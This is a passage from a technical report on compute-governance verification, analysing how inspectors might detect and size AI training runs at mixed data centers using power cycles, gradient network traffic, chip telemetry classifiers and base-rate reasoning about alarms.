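| Synchronous reinforcement learning | Bursts of training steps | Rises and falls every few minutes | Only in training phases | None | Full training state |
| Asynchronous reinforcement learning | Weak step rhythm, perhaps a dip at each weight transfer | Generators high, trainers often waiting (M) | Trainers only | None | Full training state, from the trainers |
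| Bulk evaluation | Usually none, but image generation can cause large swings (M) | Short, with a slow end | None | None | None |
| Synthetic data generation | Usually none | Steady while the queue lasts | None | None | None |
| Offline batch requests | Usually none, but a cycle if answers have equal lengths (M) | High until the work runs out (M) | None | Files in bulk | None |
| Small fine-tune | Regular steps (M) | Steady, with pauses (M) | Small, especially with LoRA | None | Small, with drops in power (M) |
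| Distillation with a live teacher | The student's steps | Depends on the balance between the models | Student only | None | The student's state |

The measured cells come from small groups of servers or from averages per chip, not from meters at whole facilities. The "None" entries for user traffic have exceptions, because a model learning to use tools may contact websites or other outside services during reinforcement learning, which could look like a hosted agent's traffic.

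The gradient column separates the workloads best, but it doesn't show how much of a site's work is training, because the chips that exchange gradients may be a minority.

### What "training" would mean for such a run

A detector could correctly report training at a site where most chips are generating text. How much of the run counts as training depends on the measure, as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model illustrates:

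| Measure | Generation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 71% | 29% |
| Energy | 88% | 12% |
| Arithmetic (estimated) | 25% | 75% |

The first two rows use Morrison and colleagues' figures. The third assumes that generating a token takes two operations per parameter, that training on it takes six, and that training uses every token once. If the run discarded half of its answers, generation's share of the arithmetic would rise to 40%.

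Generation takes so much chip time because it uses little of the chips' arithmetic capacity. The trainers processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which implies roughly 5 × 10^21 operations for the whole run, including generation, or about half the level at which the proposed agreement would require approval. An inspector who assumed that every chip worked as efficiently as in the example training run would estimate 1.4 × 10^23 operations, nearly 30 times too many.

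The definition also affects when a run reaches the limit of 10^24 operations. The asynchronous example would reach it in about 12 hours if the rule counted both generation and training, but in about 15 hours if it counted only training. A rule would also have to specify whether the operations used to train the starting model count. Olmo's pretraining took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, so if those counted, even a short reinforcement learning run would exceed the limit.

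Measurements can't settle these questions, but an inspector with taps on the internal network could count the chips that exchange gradients and the chips that only receive new weights, and record how long each group runs. Reporting those figures, rather than only a single verdict, would be useful under any of these definitions.

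## Telling workloads apart in a facility that runs several at once

Many large sites train and serve at the same time. An inspector there has three separate things to find out: whether any training is present, which racks are running it, and how much computation it uses. One good meter may settle whether training is present, but the other two are harder, and no signal covers all three well:

| Signal | Is any training present? | Which racks run it? | How much computation? |
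|---|---|---|---|
| Power cycle at the site meter | Often | No | Poor guide |
| Power cycle at rack meters | Yes | Yes, if each rack runs one job | Number of chips, but not how fast they work |
| Gradient exchange on the network | Yes | Yes | Number of chips and size of the model |
| Sudden stops and starts | Weak evidence | Yes, with rack meters | Number of chips |
| User traffic | No, it only reveals serving | No | Rough limit on the chips left over |
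| Total energy | No | No | Wide range |

### Whether any training is present

Suppose 10,000 of the example site's chips train a model while the other 90,000 serve users. The training batch is a tenth the size of the earlier run's, so each step still takes nine seconds. The serving chips run 1,000 replicas of a smaller model, each on 90 chips.

If a 10 MW training run's power drops by 30% during communication, it swings by 3 MW, with a standard deviation of 1.2 MW. A serving fleet nine times that size could have 1,000 replicas, each with a full draw of 90 kW and a standard deviation of 18 kW. If the replicas vary independently, the fleet's total power has a standard deviation of √1,000 × 18 kW, or about 0.6 MW, which is half the training run's.

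Training stands out even more in the power spectrum. Its main line has a standard deviation of about 0.8 MW, concentrated near one frequency. Serving puts only about 17 kW into each of the narrow frequency bands that a five-minute recording can separate, if its fluctuations spread evenly over the frequency range that Kimpson and colleagues assumed. If training's cadence drifted across ten bands, its line would still have about 250 kW in each.

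In their simulations, the line tracker still detected every run when training's share of the load fell to 20%. Training's share here is only 10%, so those tests don't cover this case. However, their simulated serving load fluctuated far more than a real fleet's would.

The weak point, as before, is the assumption that replicas vary independently. With 1,000 of them, even a small correlation matters:

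| Correlation between replicas | Standard deviation of total serving power | Part in one narrow frequency band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 MW | 17 kW |
| 0.1% | 0.8 MW | 24 kW |
| 1% | 1.9 MW | 55 kW |
| 10% | 5.7 MW | 167 kW |

At a correlation of about 0.35%, serving power fluctuates as much as the training run's. There is good evidence that demand is correlated. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a 24-hour record of requests to a Microsoft service. In the busiest minute, requests arrived at 1.7 times the day's average rate. In three five-minute windows, the rate in the busiest second was between 1.58 and 4.22 times the window's average. If such a surge raised the draw of every serving chip by 50 W, the site's power would jump by 4.5 MW, more than the whole training swing.

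An inspector therefore can't identify training by the size of the fluctuations alone. The spectrum still helps, because surges don't repeat every nine seconds. But the last column of the table is probably too optimistic for slow training cycles, since demand that rises and falls over several seconds causes mostly low-frequency fluctuations. If the inspector also recorded user traffic, they could estimate the effect of surges and subtract it.

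### Which racks are training

A single site meter can't locate a training run, and adding meters helps only if the jobs occupy different places. If every hall and row has the same mix of jobs, smaller meters make the contrast worse, because each one has fewer replicas whose fluctuations can cancel:

| Meter | Number needed | Training swing, jobs mixed evenly | Serving standard deviation, jobs mixed evenly | Swing per training meter, if training is kept together |
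|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 1 | 3 MW | 0.6 MW | 3 MW |
| Hall of 10,000 chips | 10 | 300 kW | 180 kW | 3 MW |
| Row of 1,000 chips | 100 | 30 kW | 57 kW | 300 kW |
| Rack of 72 chips | 1,389 | Racks are rarely mixed | Racks are rarely mixed | 22 kW |

Ten hall meters are enough to find a training run confined to one hall, but the inspector probably needs rack meters if the operator has spread the run across the site.

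Even then, a single rack's power can be misleading. If all the chips in a replica vary together, a serving rack's power has a standard deviation of about 14 kW, compared with 9 kW for a training rack. The inspector should compare racks with each other, because the power of about 139 training racks would rise and fall together, while a serving rack would match only the others that hold part of the same replica.

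Meters on a sample of racks can show that training is present and roughly how widespread it is. If 10% of the racks are training, a random sample of 44 will include at least one of them 99% of the time. Determining which workload each rack is running requires a meter on every rack, or network data that links the unmetered racks to the metered ones.

Engineers face a similar problem in buildings when they try to work out from one electricity meter which appliances are running. *WattScope* (Guan, Bashir and colleagues, 2023) adapts one of the methods they use to data centers. The software splits the power of a server or rack into estimates for individual jobs, and its error was often below about 10%. According to the paper, the building methods work best on loads that are large, cycle regularly or have a few distinct power levels, and less well on noisy loads or when many loads share a meter.

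This is encouraging because a large training run has all the favorable properties, but Guan and colleagues tested ordinary cloud jobs, not AI training. They had no power measurements for individual jobs, so they calculated each job's power from processor and memory use recorded every five minutes. Readings that far apart would miss a nine-second cycle. The software also gets a list of jobs and their general behavior from the operator's scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers. An inspector could use the same approach to check an operator's list, but the study doesn't show that the approach would work without one.

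For training runs, there are three practical ways to separate the loads:

- **By frequency.** The inspector can filter out each run's line in turn. This works poorly if two runs have nearly the same cadence, or if a harmonic of one falls on the main line of another.
- **By network group.** Chips that exchange gradients belong to the same run. Once the inspector has found the group from the traffic, adding up the power of its racks gives the power of the run.
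- **By on-off events.** When a run stops, all its racks drop to near idle together. The 10,000-chip run would cut site power by about 7.5 MW, as much as 111 replicas failing at once.

Grouping racks by the network traffic between them is the most reliable way to find the ones running a training job, because it doesn't depend on how their power draw behaves. Stops and restarts are a useful check. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a 10,000-chip training run would stop about every five hours, and an inspector with a power meter on each rack could note which racks' power dropped each time.

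On-off events also give a better estimate of the run's size than the training cycle does. A 3 MW cycle could come from 10,000 chips whose power drops by 30%, or from about 3,200 chips whose power drops by 95%. In an on-off event, each chip's power drops to near idle, and the size of that drop varies less from one run to another, unless batteries or dummy work mask it.

None of these methods can fully separate jobs that share the same chips. Gao and colleagues describe a system that keeps two models in each GPU's memory, one to serve users and the other to generate answers for reinforcement learning when the GPU has spare capacity. A rack meter would record only their combined power use. Operators want to run both because serving leaves much of the hardware idle. In a test that replayed real traffic, serving alone used 18.9% of the GPUs' computing capacity on average.

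The weight updates would still show that the facility was doing something besides ordinary serving, but they may be smaller than full copies of the model. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the weights didn't change between updates, so their system sends only the changes. A separate training cluster, which may be in another data center, still computes the gradients.

### How much computation the training uses

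Once the inspector knows which racks are training, it is tempting to add up their energy and divide by the energy per operation. The trouble is that the energy per operation isn't fixed. Arithmetic switches transistors on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. The energy of one operation is roughly

share of the circuits that switch × capacitance per operation × voltage²

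Clock speed doesn't appear in this formula. A faster clock increases the number of operations per second and the power used, but it changes the energy per operation only if the voltage changes too.

In their study of power and computation, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much these factors matter on an Nvidia A100:

| What varies | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit integers to 32-bit floating point | 13.5 |
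| The values being multiplied | 1.9 |
| Where the chip keeps the data | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

Number format matters most because longer numbers need more circuitry. The values matter because multiplying by zero, for example, switches few transistors. The data's location made little difference in this test, which involved a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It would probably matter much more in decode, where the chip keeps fetching weights from memory.

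Across all the tests, an operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). For 16-bit floating-point numbers alone, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. If a cluster of A100s used 600 MWh for such work, it could have performed between 1 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations, so even knowing the number format, the inspector couldn't tell whether it had just reached the limit or doubled it. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power measurements alone constrain the amount of computation only weakly.

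Serving and training can use different amounts of energy per operation, so one average for a mixed site would be wrong for both. The H200 test described earlier implies roughly 7 picojoules per operation in serving, leaving out the work of reading prompts, while the example training run uses about 2.4. Subtracting estimated serving power from the site's total can also give a poor estimate of training power. If the 90,000 serving chips average 63 MW, a 5% error in estimating their power is about 3 MW, a third of the training run's draw.

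Counting chips and hours is a better approach. It gives a maximum number of operations, though not the exact number, and doesn't depend on energy. At a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second per chip, 10,000 chips need at least 28 hours to reach 10^24 operations, or 14 hours if the job uses an 8-bit format that doubles the peak rate. The example run would take about 69 hours, so the maximum is well above the number of operations performed, but it is enough to rule out 10^24 operations for a 10,000-chip job that lasted only an afternoon.

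For a more accurate figure, the inspector would need the model's size and token count. The operator could supply both, and the inspector could check the reported size against the volume of gradient traffic. Baker and colleagues' proposed compute accounting also requires predicting a job's utilization and power from its description, which they list as an open research problem.

### Fleets that switch between serving and training

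A map of which racks are training can go out of date within a day, because companies lend their serving chips to other work when demand is low. *Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers from ByteDance and two Hong Kong universities, describes an early scheduler for doing this. In one ByteDance serving cluster of about 4,000 GPUs, about 2.2 times as many GPUs were in use at the daily peak as at the low point, and 65% were in use on average. The scheduler lent idle servers to training jobs and took them back when demand rose. It lent whole servers so that training wouldn't slow down serving on the same machine. This also helps an inspector, because each server then does only one kind of work at a time.

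Several companies now routinely lend serving capacity to training. According to *Day 6*, DeepSeek's overview of its serving system, the company uses all its servers for users at busy times of day and moves some to research and training at night. On the day the overview describes, serving used about 227 servers on average, 51 fewer than at the peak. That difference equals about 410 GPUs available around the clock. If they all trained at the example run's rate per chip, they would perform about 1.4 × 10^22 operations a day and take about 70 days to reach 10^24, so borrowed capacity at a service of that size is a slow way to carry out a very large run. At the example site, the same share of chips would reach that total in about 40 hours.

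*Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) describes how the video-generation company Runway moves servers between separate production and research clusters. Runway's demand can fall by more than half between the morning peak and the evening low. A controller moves the servers on a schedule with five time windows, such as weekday nights. On one night it moved an entire block of serving GPUs to research. Some research servers never move, and jobs on the borrowed ones must be interruptible so that production can take the servers back when it needs them.

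Runway's system would be fairly easy to follow from outside. Moving a server takes 20 to 60 minutes, because engineers have to shut it down in one cluster and rebuild it in the other. Rack power should fall during that time, so even a meter read once a minute could record the move. The controller also keeps its schedules in files, which an inspector could compare with the meter readings.

Newer systems switch much faster. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Ant Group that puts an idle model to sleep and wakes it in about four seconds. The paper also analyzes a week of traffic to 1,100 GPUs that served less popular models. If the system lent out a GPU after 60 seconds without a request, the owner would take it back about 99 times a day, and half of the loans would last about a minute or less. A five-minute recording of one rack could then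 include several jobs.

The borrowers in this system are batch inference and the generation stage of reinforcement learning, which can pause or restart individual requests. An ordinary training run would run poorly on such short loans, because losing one server stops all the others, so the lending is less of a problem for the inspector than it may seem. Longer gaps would suit training better, and 59% of the idle time in Shi and colleagues' data fell in gaps of more than an hour. They estimate that up to 38% of the GPU time could be lent, but this assumes ideal conditions, including borrowers with unlimited work.

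Training at night on chips that serve inference during the day can flatten the daily power cycle, as overnight batch work can. But if the training is synchronized, a new line should appear in the spectrum of the facility's power draw each night and disappear before the morning peak, so an inspector who recorded only in the afternoon would miss it.

### When small training jobs are allowed

If an agreement permits small training runs, a mixed site could be running some training almost all the time. Lim, Do and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Job Scheduling Using an Idle Inference GPU Pool*, report that LG AI Research ran 85 jobs on idle serving GPUs between November 2025 and January 2026. The jobs included training, evaluation and data generation, and used 95,000 GPU-hours in total. At the example run's rate per chip, the average job would have performed about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, a sixth of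 the level at which the proposed agreement would require approval. All 85 together would have performed about 1.4 × 10^23.

A correct alarm from the line tracker would be little use at such a site. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, leaving out the small background jobs when setting the alarm threshold changed the detection rate by at most two percentage points. But the simulations always used the same number of small jobs, while a research team's workload changes from day to day. If the inspector set the threshold during a quiet week, ordinary fine-tuning could trigger alarms during a busy one.

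Many small jobs also crowd the spectrum. A line at 1 Hz is about 0.06 Hz wide, so only about 22 such lines fit in the tracker's search band without overlapping. With more jobs than that, the lines would start to merge, and a larger run's line would have to stand out above all of them.

The 1 MW minimum amplitude suggested earlier would remove many unwanted alarms, but it could also exclude runs that matter. It would exclude any run that has the example run's power cycle and uses fewer than about 8,900 chips. A run just below that size could reach 10^24 operations in a little over three days. The inspector therefore has to consider how long a line lasts as well as how strong it is.

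It would be more practical to ask the operator for a list of permitted jobs, with each job's racks and running times, and then look for training that isn't on the list. A listed job on 1,000 chips should produce the same rhythm in about 14 racks, and gradient traffic only among those racks. Such a job would take about seven hours to reach the 10^22 operations that require approval, so one that ran all weekend would be worth checking.

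## How accurately the signals classify a workload

In published tests on single chips and servers, software distinguishes training from other work with 97 to 98% accuracy. Comparable tests of whole data centers have so far used only simulated readings. Even if the same accuracy held there, an inspector watching many sites could get as many false alarms as correct ones, because few of the sites would be running training.

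### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report the broadest set of measurements in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and recorded nine telemetry readings once a second: power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, how busy the GPU and its memory were, and the data going into and out of the GPU.

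A random forest, a method in which many decision trees vote, labeled each 30-second window of the recordings as training or not. It used 166 features of each window, such as average power and whether the power pattern repeated. On runs that were not used to build it, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of the training windows, with a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

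The classifier is more accurate on a new type of GPU when its training data covers a wider variety of hardware. When it was trained on data from a single consumer GPU, its accuracy on data-center GPUs often fell below 50%. When it was trained on data from eight of the nine types, its accuracy on the ninth was at least 99.8%. However, many workloads ran on several types of GPU, so the training data already included many of the programs used in that test. When Rahman and Tajdari left one ordinary workload at a time out of the training data, accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6%.

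The classifier needs to follow the readings over time. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a simpler test based on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. On an H100, 101 of 286 non-training setups (35%) had arithmetic intensities in the same range as training. Prefill's intensity could be almost identical to training's, while decode's was very different.

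They also argue that energy use is a hard signal to evade, because training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on it. The ratio holds per token, but the telemetry doesn't count tokens. A serving chip that processes three times as many tokens could use as much energy.

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released labeled recordings of 3,430 supercomputer jobs, with seven GPU readings for each. Its best method correctly identified the type of neural network, out of 26, from one minute of data about 93% of the time. All the labeled jobs were training, so this older result doesn't show how well anyone could tell training from serving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a 95% result from the same data as accuracy in identifying AI training, which probably overstates what that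 result measured.

Heim and colleagues also cite the 95% result but doubt it would hold in a commercial data center. In most such studies, the researchers ran the jobs themselves, with standardized software on a few hardware setups. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

Disguising training can make it much harder to detect. In the hardest case Rahman and Tajdari tried, their classifier detected only 43% of the training.

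### Current in the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used one signal instead of nine but sampled it far more often. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current supplied to one H200 GPU. The recordings covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. Labeling every recording as training would have been 55% accurate.

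Accuracy was still 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the probe's sampling rate from about 10 million samples per second to 38,000, because nearly all the useful signal was below 20,000 hertz. A cheaper probe might therefore be good enough, though 38,000 samples per second is still 3,800 times the rate suggested earlier for a facility meter.

Two features of the recordings limit how far the 97% result generalizes. The inference recordings contain only prefill-style passes, with no decode, so they leave out much of what a chat service does. Every training recording also contains at least one complete optimizer update, the clearest sign of training. At the example site, where a step takes nine seconds, a random five-second recording would contain a complete update at most 56% of the time, though a longer recording would fix this.

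High accuracy on one set of recordings does not guarantee high accuracy on another, even from the same type of GPU. Kimpson tested two versions of a classifier published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings of a smaller model, made on the same type of GPU they had used. The version built from ordinary recordings misclassified 2.4% of prefill as training. The version built with additional recordings of disguised training misclassified all of it. Kimpson then built a third classifier from new recordings, following the published design, and it also misclassified all the prefill.

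### Checking a chip against its declared work

An inspector can ask the operator what a chip is doing and check whether the chip's readings match the answer, instead of trying to recognize training from the readings alone. Scher and Thiergart proposed calibrating measurements at each site in this way, and Kimpson tried it on one GPU.

1. He recorded the declared work, which consisted of prefill, decode and idle time.
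2. He fitted a model called an isolation forest to those recordings. It gives a high score to any five-second window that is easy to separate from them.
3. He set a threshold that only 5% of the windows in a second set of declared recordings exceeded.
4. He raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive windows, each starting a second after the last, exceeded the threshold.

The full dataset contained 23.4 hours of recordings. On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had placed within declared serving. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, perhaps because of the previous episode, so those 47 detections are weaker evidence.

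The monitor also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 28 minutes of serving, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about six an hour.

For comparison, Kimpson trained a classifier on labeled examples from the same GPU, which is the easiest case. That classifier also found all 188 episodes.

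| | Classifier | Check against declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this training? | Is this what the operator declared? |
| Examples needed | Training and other work | Declared work, plus some training to test the monitor |
| Main source of error | Work or hardware unlike the examples | Declared work missing from the recordings |
| False alarms in 28 minutes of serving | 3 | 0 |
| Response to undeclared non-AI work | No alarm | In alarm 99.8% of the time |

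In the last row, hidden training and harmless non-AI programs got similar scores, so an alarm from the declaration check is not evidence of training in particular. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation.

The check can also fail without warning. If an inspector includes idle time in the recordings that set the threshold but forgets it in the ones that define normal work, idle time looks unfamiliar and gets high scores, which push the threshold up. When Kimpson reproduced this mistake, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm during declared work. The inspector could find the fault by running a known training job from time to time, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the windows from such jobs.

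Classification is harder when an agreement allows small fine-tuning jobs. The recordings of declared work have to include those jobs, so the monitor learns to treat training as normal. In Kimpson's test, once training made up 7% of the recordings that defined normal work, the monitor flagged no part of a full fine-tuning run that was not in those recordings. An inspector at a mixed site would therefore need another way to tell a small permitted job from a large prohibited run, such as counting the racks that work in step.

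Heim and colleagues suggest using both approaches. A cloud company would ask customers what they plan to run, use a classifier to check their answers, and investigate when the classifier's confidence is low. This seems sensible, since a classifier could rule out much of the unexpected but harmless activity that a declaration check would flag.

### From one chip to a whole site

The closest thing to a measured test of a shared meter is *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020), a supercomputer study done from 2015 to 2017, before the boom in language models. Copos and Peisert put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 servers, took 120 readings per second, and tried to identify ten scientific programs. With one program running at a time, their method did well on six and badly on three. When it reported an integer-sorting program, for example, it was right only 17% of the time.

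Copos and Peisert then simulated a busier rack by adding recordings together. Average accuracy fell as the number of jobs grew, and false alarms increased more than misses did. Accuracy held up better for programs that used a lot of power in a distinctive pattern. The method still identified one of them about 93% of the time while ten other programs were running. This is encouraging for detecting large training runs, which have both properties, but none of the programs was an AI workload.

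The results from single chips don't carry over to a site meter. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe responds only to changes faster than 34 hertz, while a meter that takes ten readings per second can capture only changes slower than 5 hertz. Because these ranges don't overlap, the 97% accuracy doesn't show how accurately the meter could classify a workload.

Rahman and Tajdari sampled their telemetry slowly enough for a facility meter to keep up, but power is only one of its nine readings. On a desktop computer, they compared the GPU's power reading with that of a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, each extra watt at the GPU added about 0.97 W at the wall, with a typical error of 38 W. The plug therefore tracked GPU power fairly well through one power supply, but it can't measure memory use or clock speeds.

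The workloads were also much smaller than those at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs in one server and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, while Kimpson's model had 168 million. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test a service with many simultaneous users.

Scale could also make training easier to detect. Kimpson and colleagues attribute most of the power cycle at a large site to servers waiting for gradients from one another, which a single server never does. Accuracy at a large site could therefore be higher or lower than in the single-chip results.

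| Study | Where it measured | Readings per second | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip telemetry | 1 | 1,404 runs on up to eight GPUs | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply cable | 10 million | 930 recordings of one GPU | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Supply cable | 200,000 | 23.4 hours from one GPU | All 188 episodes found, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
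| Copos and Peisert | Rack power supply | 120 | 50 runs of each program | Six of ten programs identified well when running alone |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | 20 | 200 simulated recordings of each kind | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms |

In April 2026, Ansari found no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power readings, and warned that these readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Researchers have since measured false alarms on single GPUs, but the October 2026 figures for a site meter come from simulation, so the rate at a real data center still seems to be unknown.

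### What an alarm means when training is rare

Suppose an agreement covers 200 sites that have all declared that they only serve users, but two are running prohibited training. An inspector tests each site once, with the simulated detector's 96% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate. On average, the two training sites produce 1.9 alarms and the 198 honest sites produce 2.0, so only about half of the alarms come from sites that are training.

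Copos and Peisert mention the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test. Accuracy figures can encourage this mistake. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99% of these sites correctly, a higher accuracy than Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2%.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
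|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1.9 | 9.9 | 16% |
| 98.9% (chip telemetry) | 3.1% | 2.0 | 6.1 | 25% |
| 96% (simulated site meter) | 1% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 96% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 91% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more here than catching the last few percent of training runs. If half the sites were training, about 99% of the alarms from the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct.

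Continuous monitoring produces many more alarms. At the rate calculated earlier for five-minute tests, each honest site would produce about three false alarms a day, and all 198 would produce about 570. The two training sites would together produce about 550 alarms a day, or about 276 each, so the inspector could easily identify them by counting alarms per site.

Counting doesn't help with persistent false alarms caused by a pump or power controller. If four honest sites had such equipment, six sites would be in alarm all day, and only two of them would be training. A visit or a different kind of measurement could tell the training sites from the others.

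### Combining signals

An inspector can combine evidence with likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a reading is the chance of getting it if the site is training, divided by the chance of getting it if the site is only serving. Multiplying the odds of training by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after the reading = odds before × likelihood ratio

In the example, the odds of training start at 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. A power alarm has a likelihood ratio of 96% / 1% = 96, which raises the odds to 0.97 to 1, or a 49% chance of training.

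Now suppose the inspector also has a network test that finds a gradient-like exchange at 90% of training sites and 2% of serving sites. These rates are assumed, since nobody has measured them. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 45, and a negative result has a ratio of about 0.1. If the two tests err independently, a positive result raises the chance of training from 49% to about 98%, or odds of about 44 to 1, while a negative result lowers it to about 9%.

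Multiplying in this way can give a badly wrong answer when signals are related. Suppose the inspector puts two identical power meters on the same cable. Both raise an alarm, and multiplying 96 by 96 gives a 99% chance of training. But whatever set off the first meter would almost certainly set off the second, so the chance is still about 49%. The heat leaving the building also adds little, because it is mostly a delayed and smoothed copy of the power signal.

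Network traffic and power are less closely related, but the same innocent job can affect both. A group of prefill chips working through documents of equal length could produce a slow rhythm in its power draw and in its network traffic. Suppose such jobs cause a fifth of the false power alarms, and the network test mistakes 90% of them for training. Among serving sites that have already set off the power alarm, the chance of a positive network test is then

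0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 2% = 19.6%

The likelihood ratio of the network test falls from 45 to 4.6, and the chance that a workload is training when both alarms go off falls from 98% to 82%.

Missed detections can be correlated too. If the power test misses 4% of training runs, the network test misses 10%, and the misses are independent, both tests would miss only 0.4% of runs. But training methods that rarely combine gradients weaken both signals. If 3% of runs used such a method and neither test could detect them, both would miss at least 3% of runs.

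To get the second ratio right, an inspector needs to know how often the network test is positive at sites that have already set off the power alarm. That requires simultaneous recordings of both signals from the same sites. Results from single chips suggest these recordings would be worth collecting. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, logistic regression, which gives each telemetry feature a fixed weight and adds them up, reached 90% accuracy. The random forest reached 98% with the same features, probably because it can account for how they interact.

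The supercomputer data support the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues got their best accuracy, 93%, from 28 numbers that described how much the seven sensors' readings varied and how they varied together. On the same recordings, a more conventional summary of the raw readings gave 90%.

Combining readings from many chips also depends on whether their errors are independent. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, probes on all 100,000 chips at the example site would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. A large training run would affect thousands of chips at once, so the inspector could ignore isolated alarms. With a 3% false-alarm rate and independent errors, the chance that at least ten of 20 sampled serving chips would raise false alarms at the same time is about one in ten billion.

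The errors might not be independent, though, because chips in a serving fleet often run the same software. If a classifier mistakes prefill for training on one chip, as happened in Kimpson's tests, it will probably do the same on all the others running prefill. Checking more chips then makes the inspector more confident in the same mistake. Adding a different kind of signal helps more, because it is less likely to fail for the same reason. For example, a pump's power draw can cycle like that of a training run, but a pump doesn't send gradients over the network.
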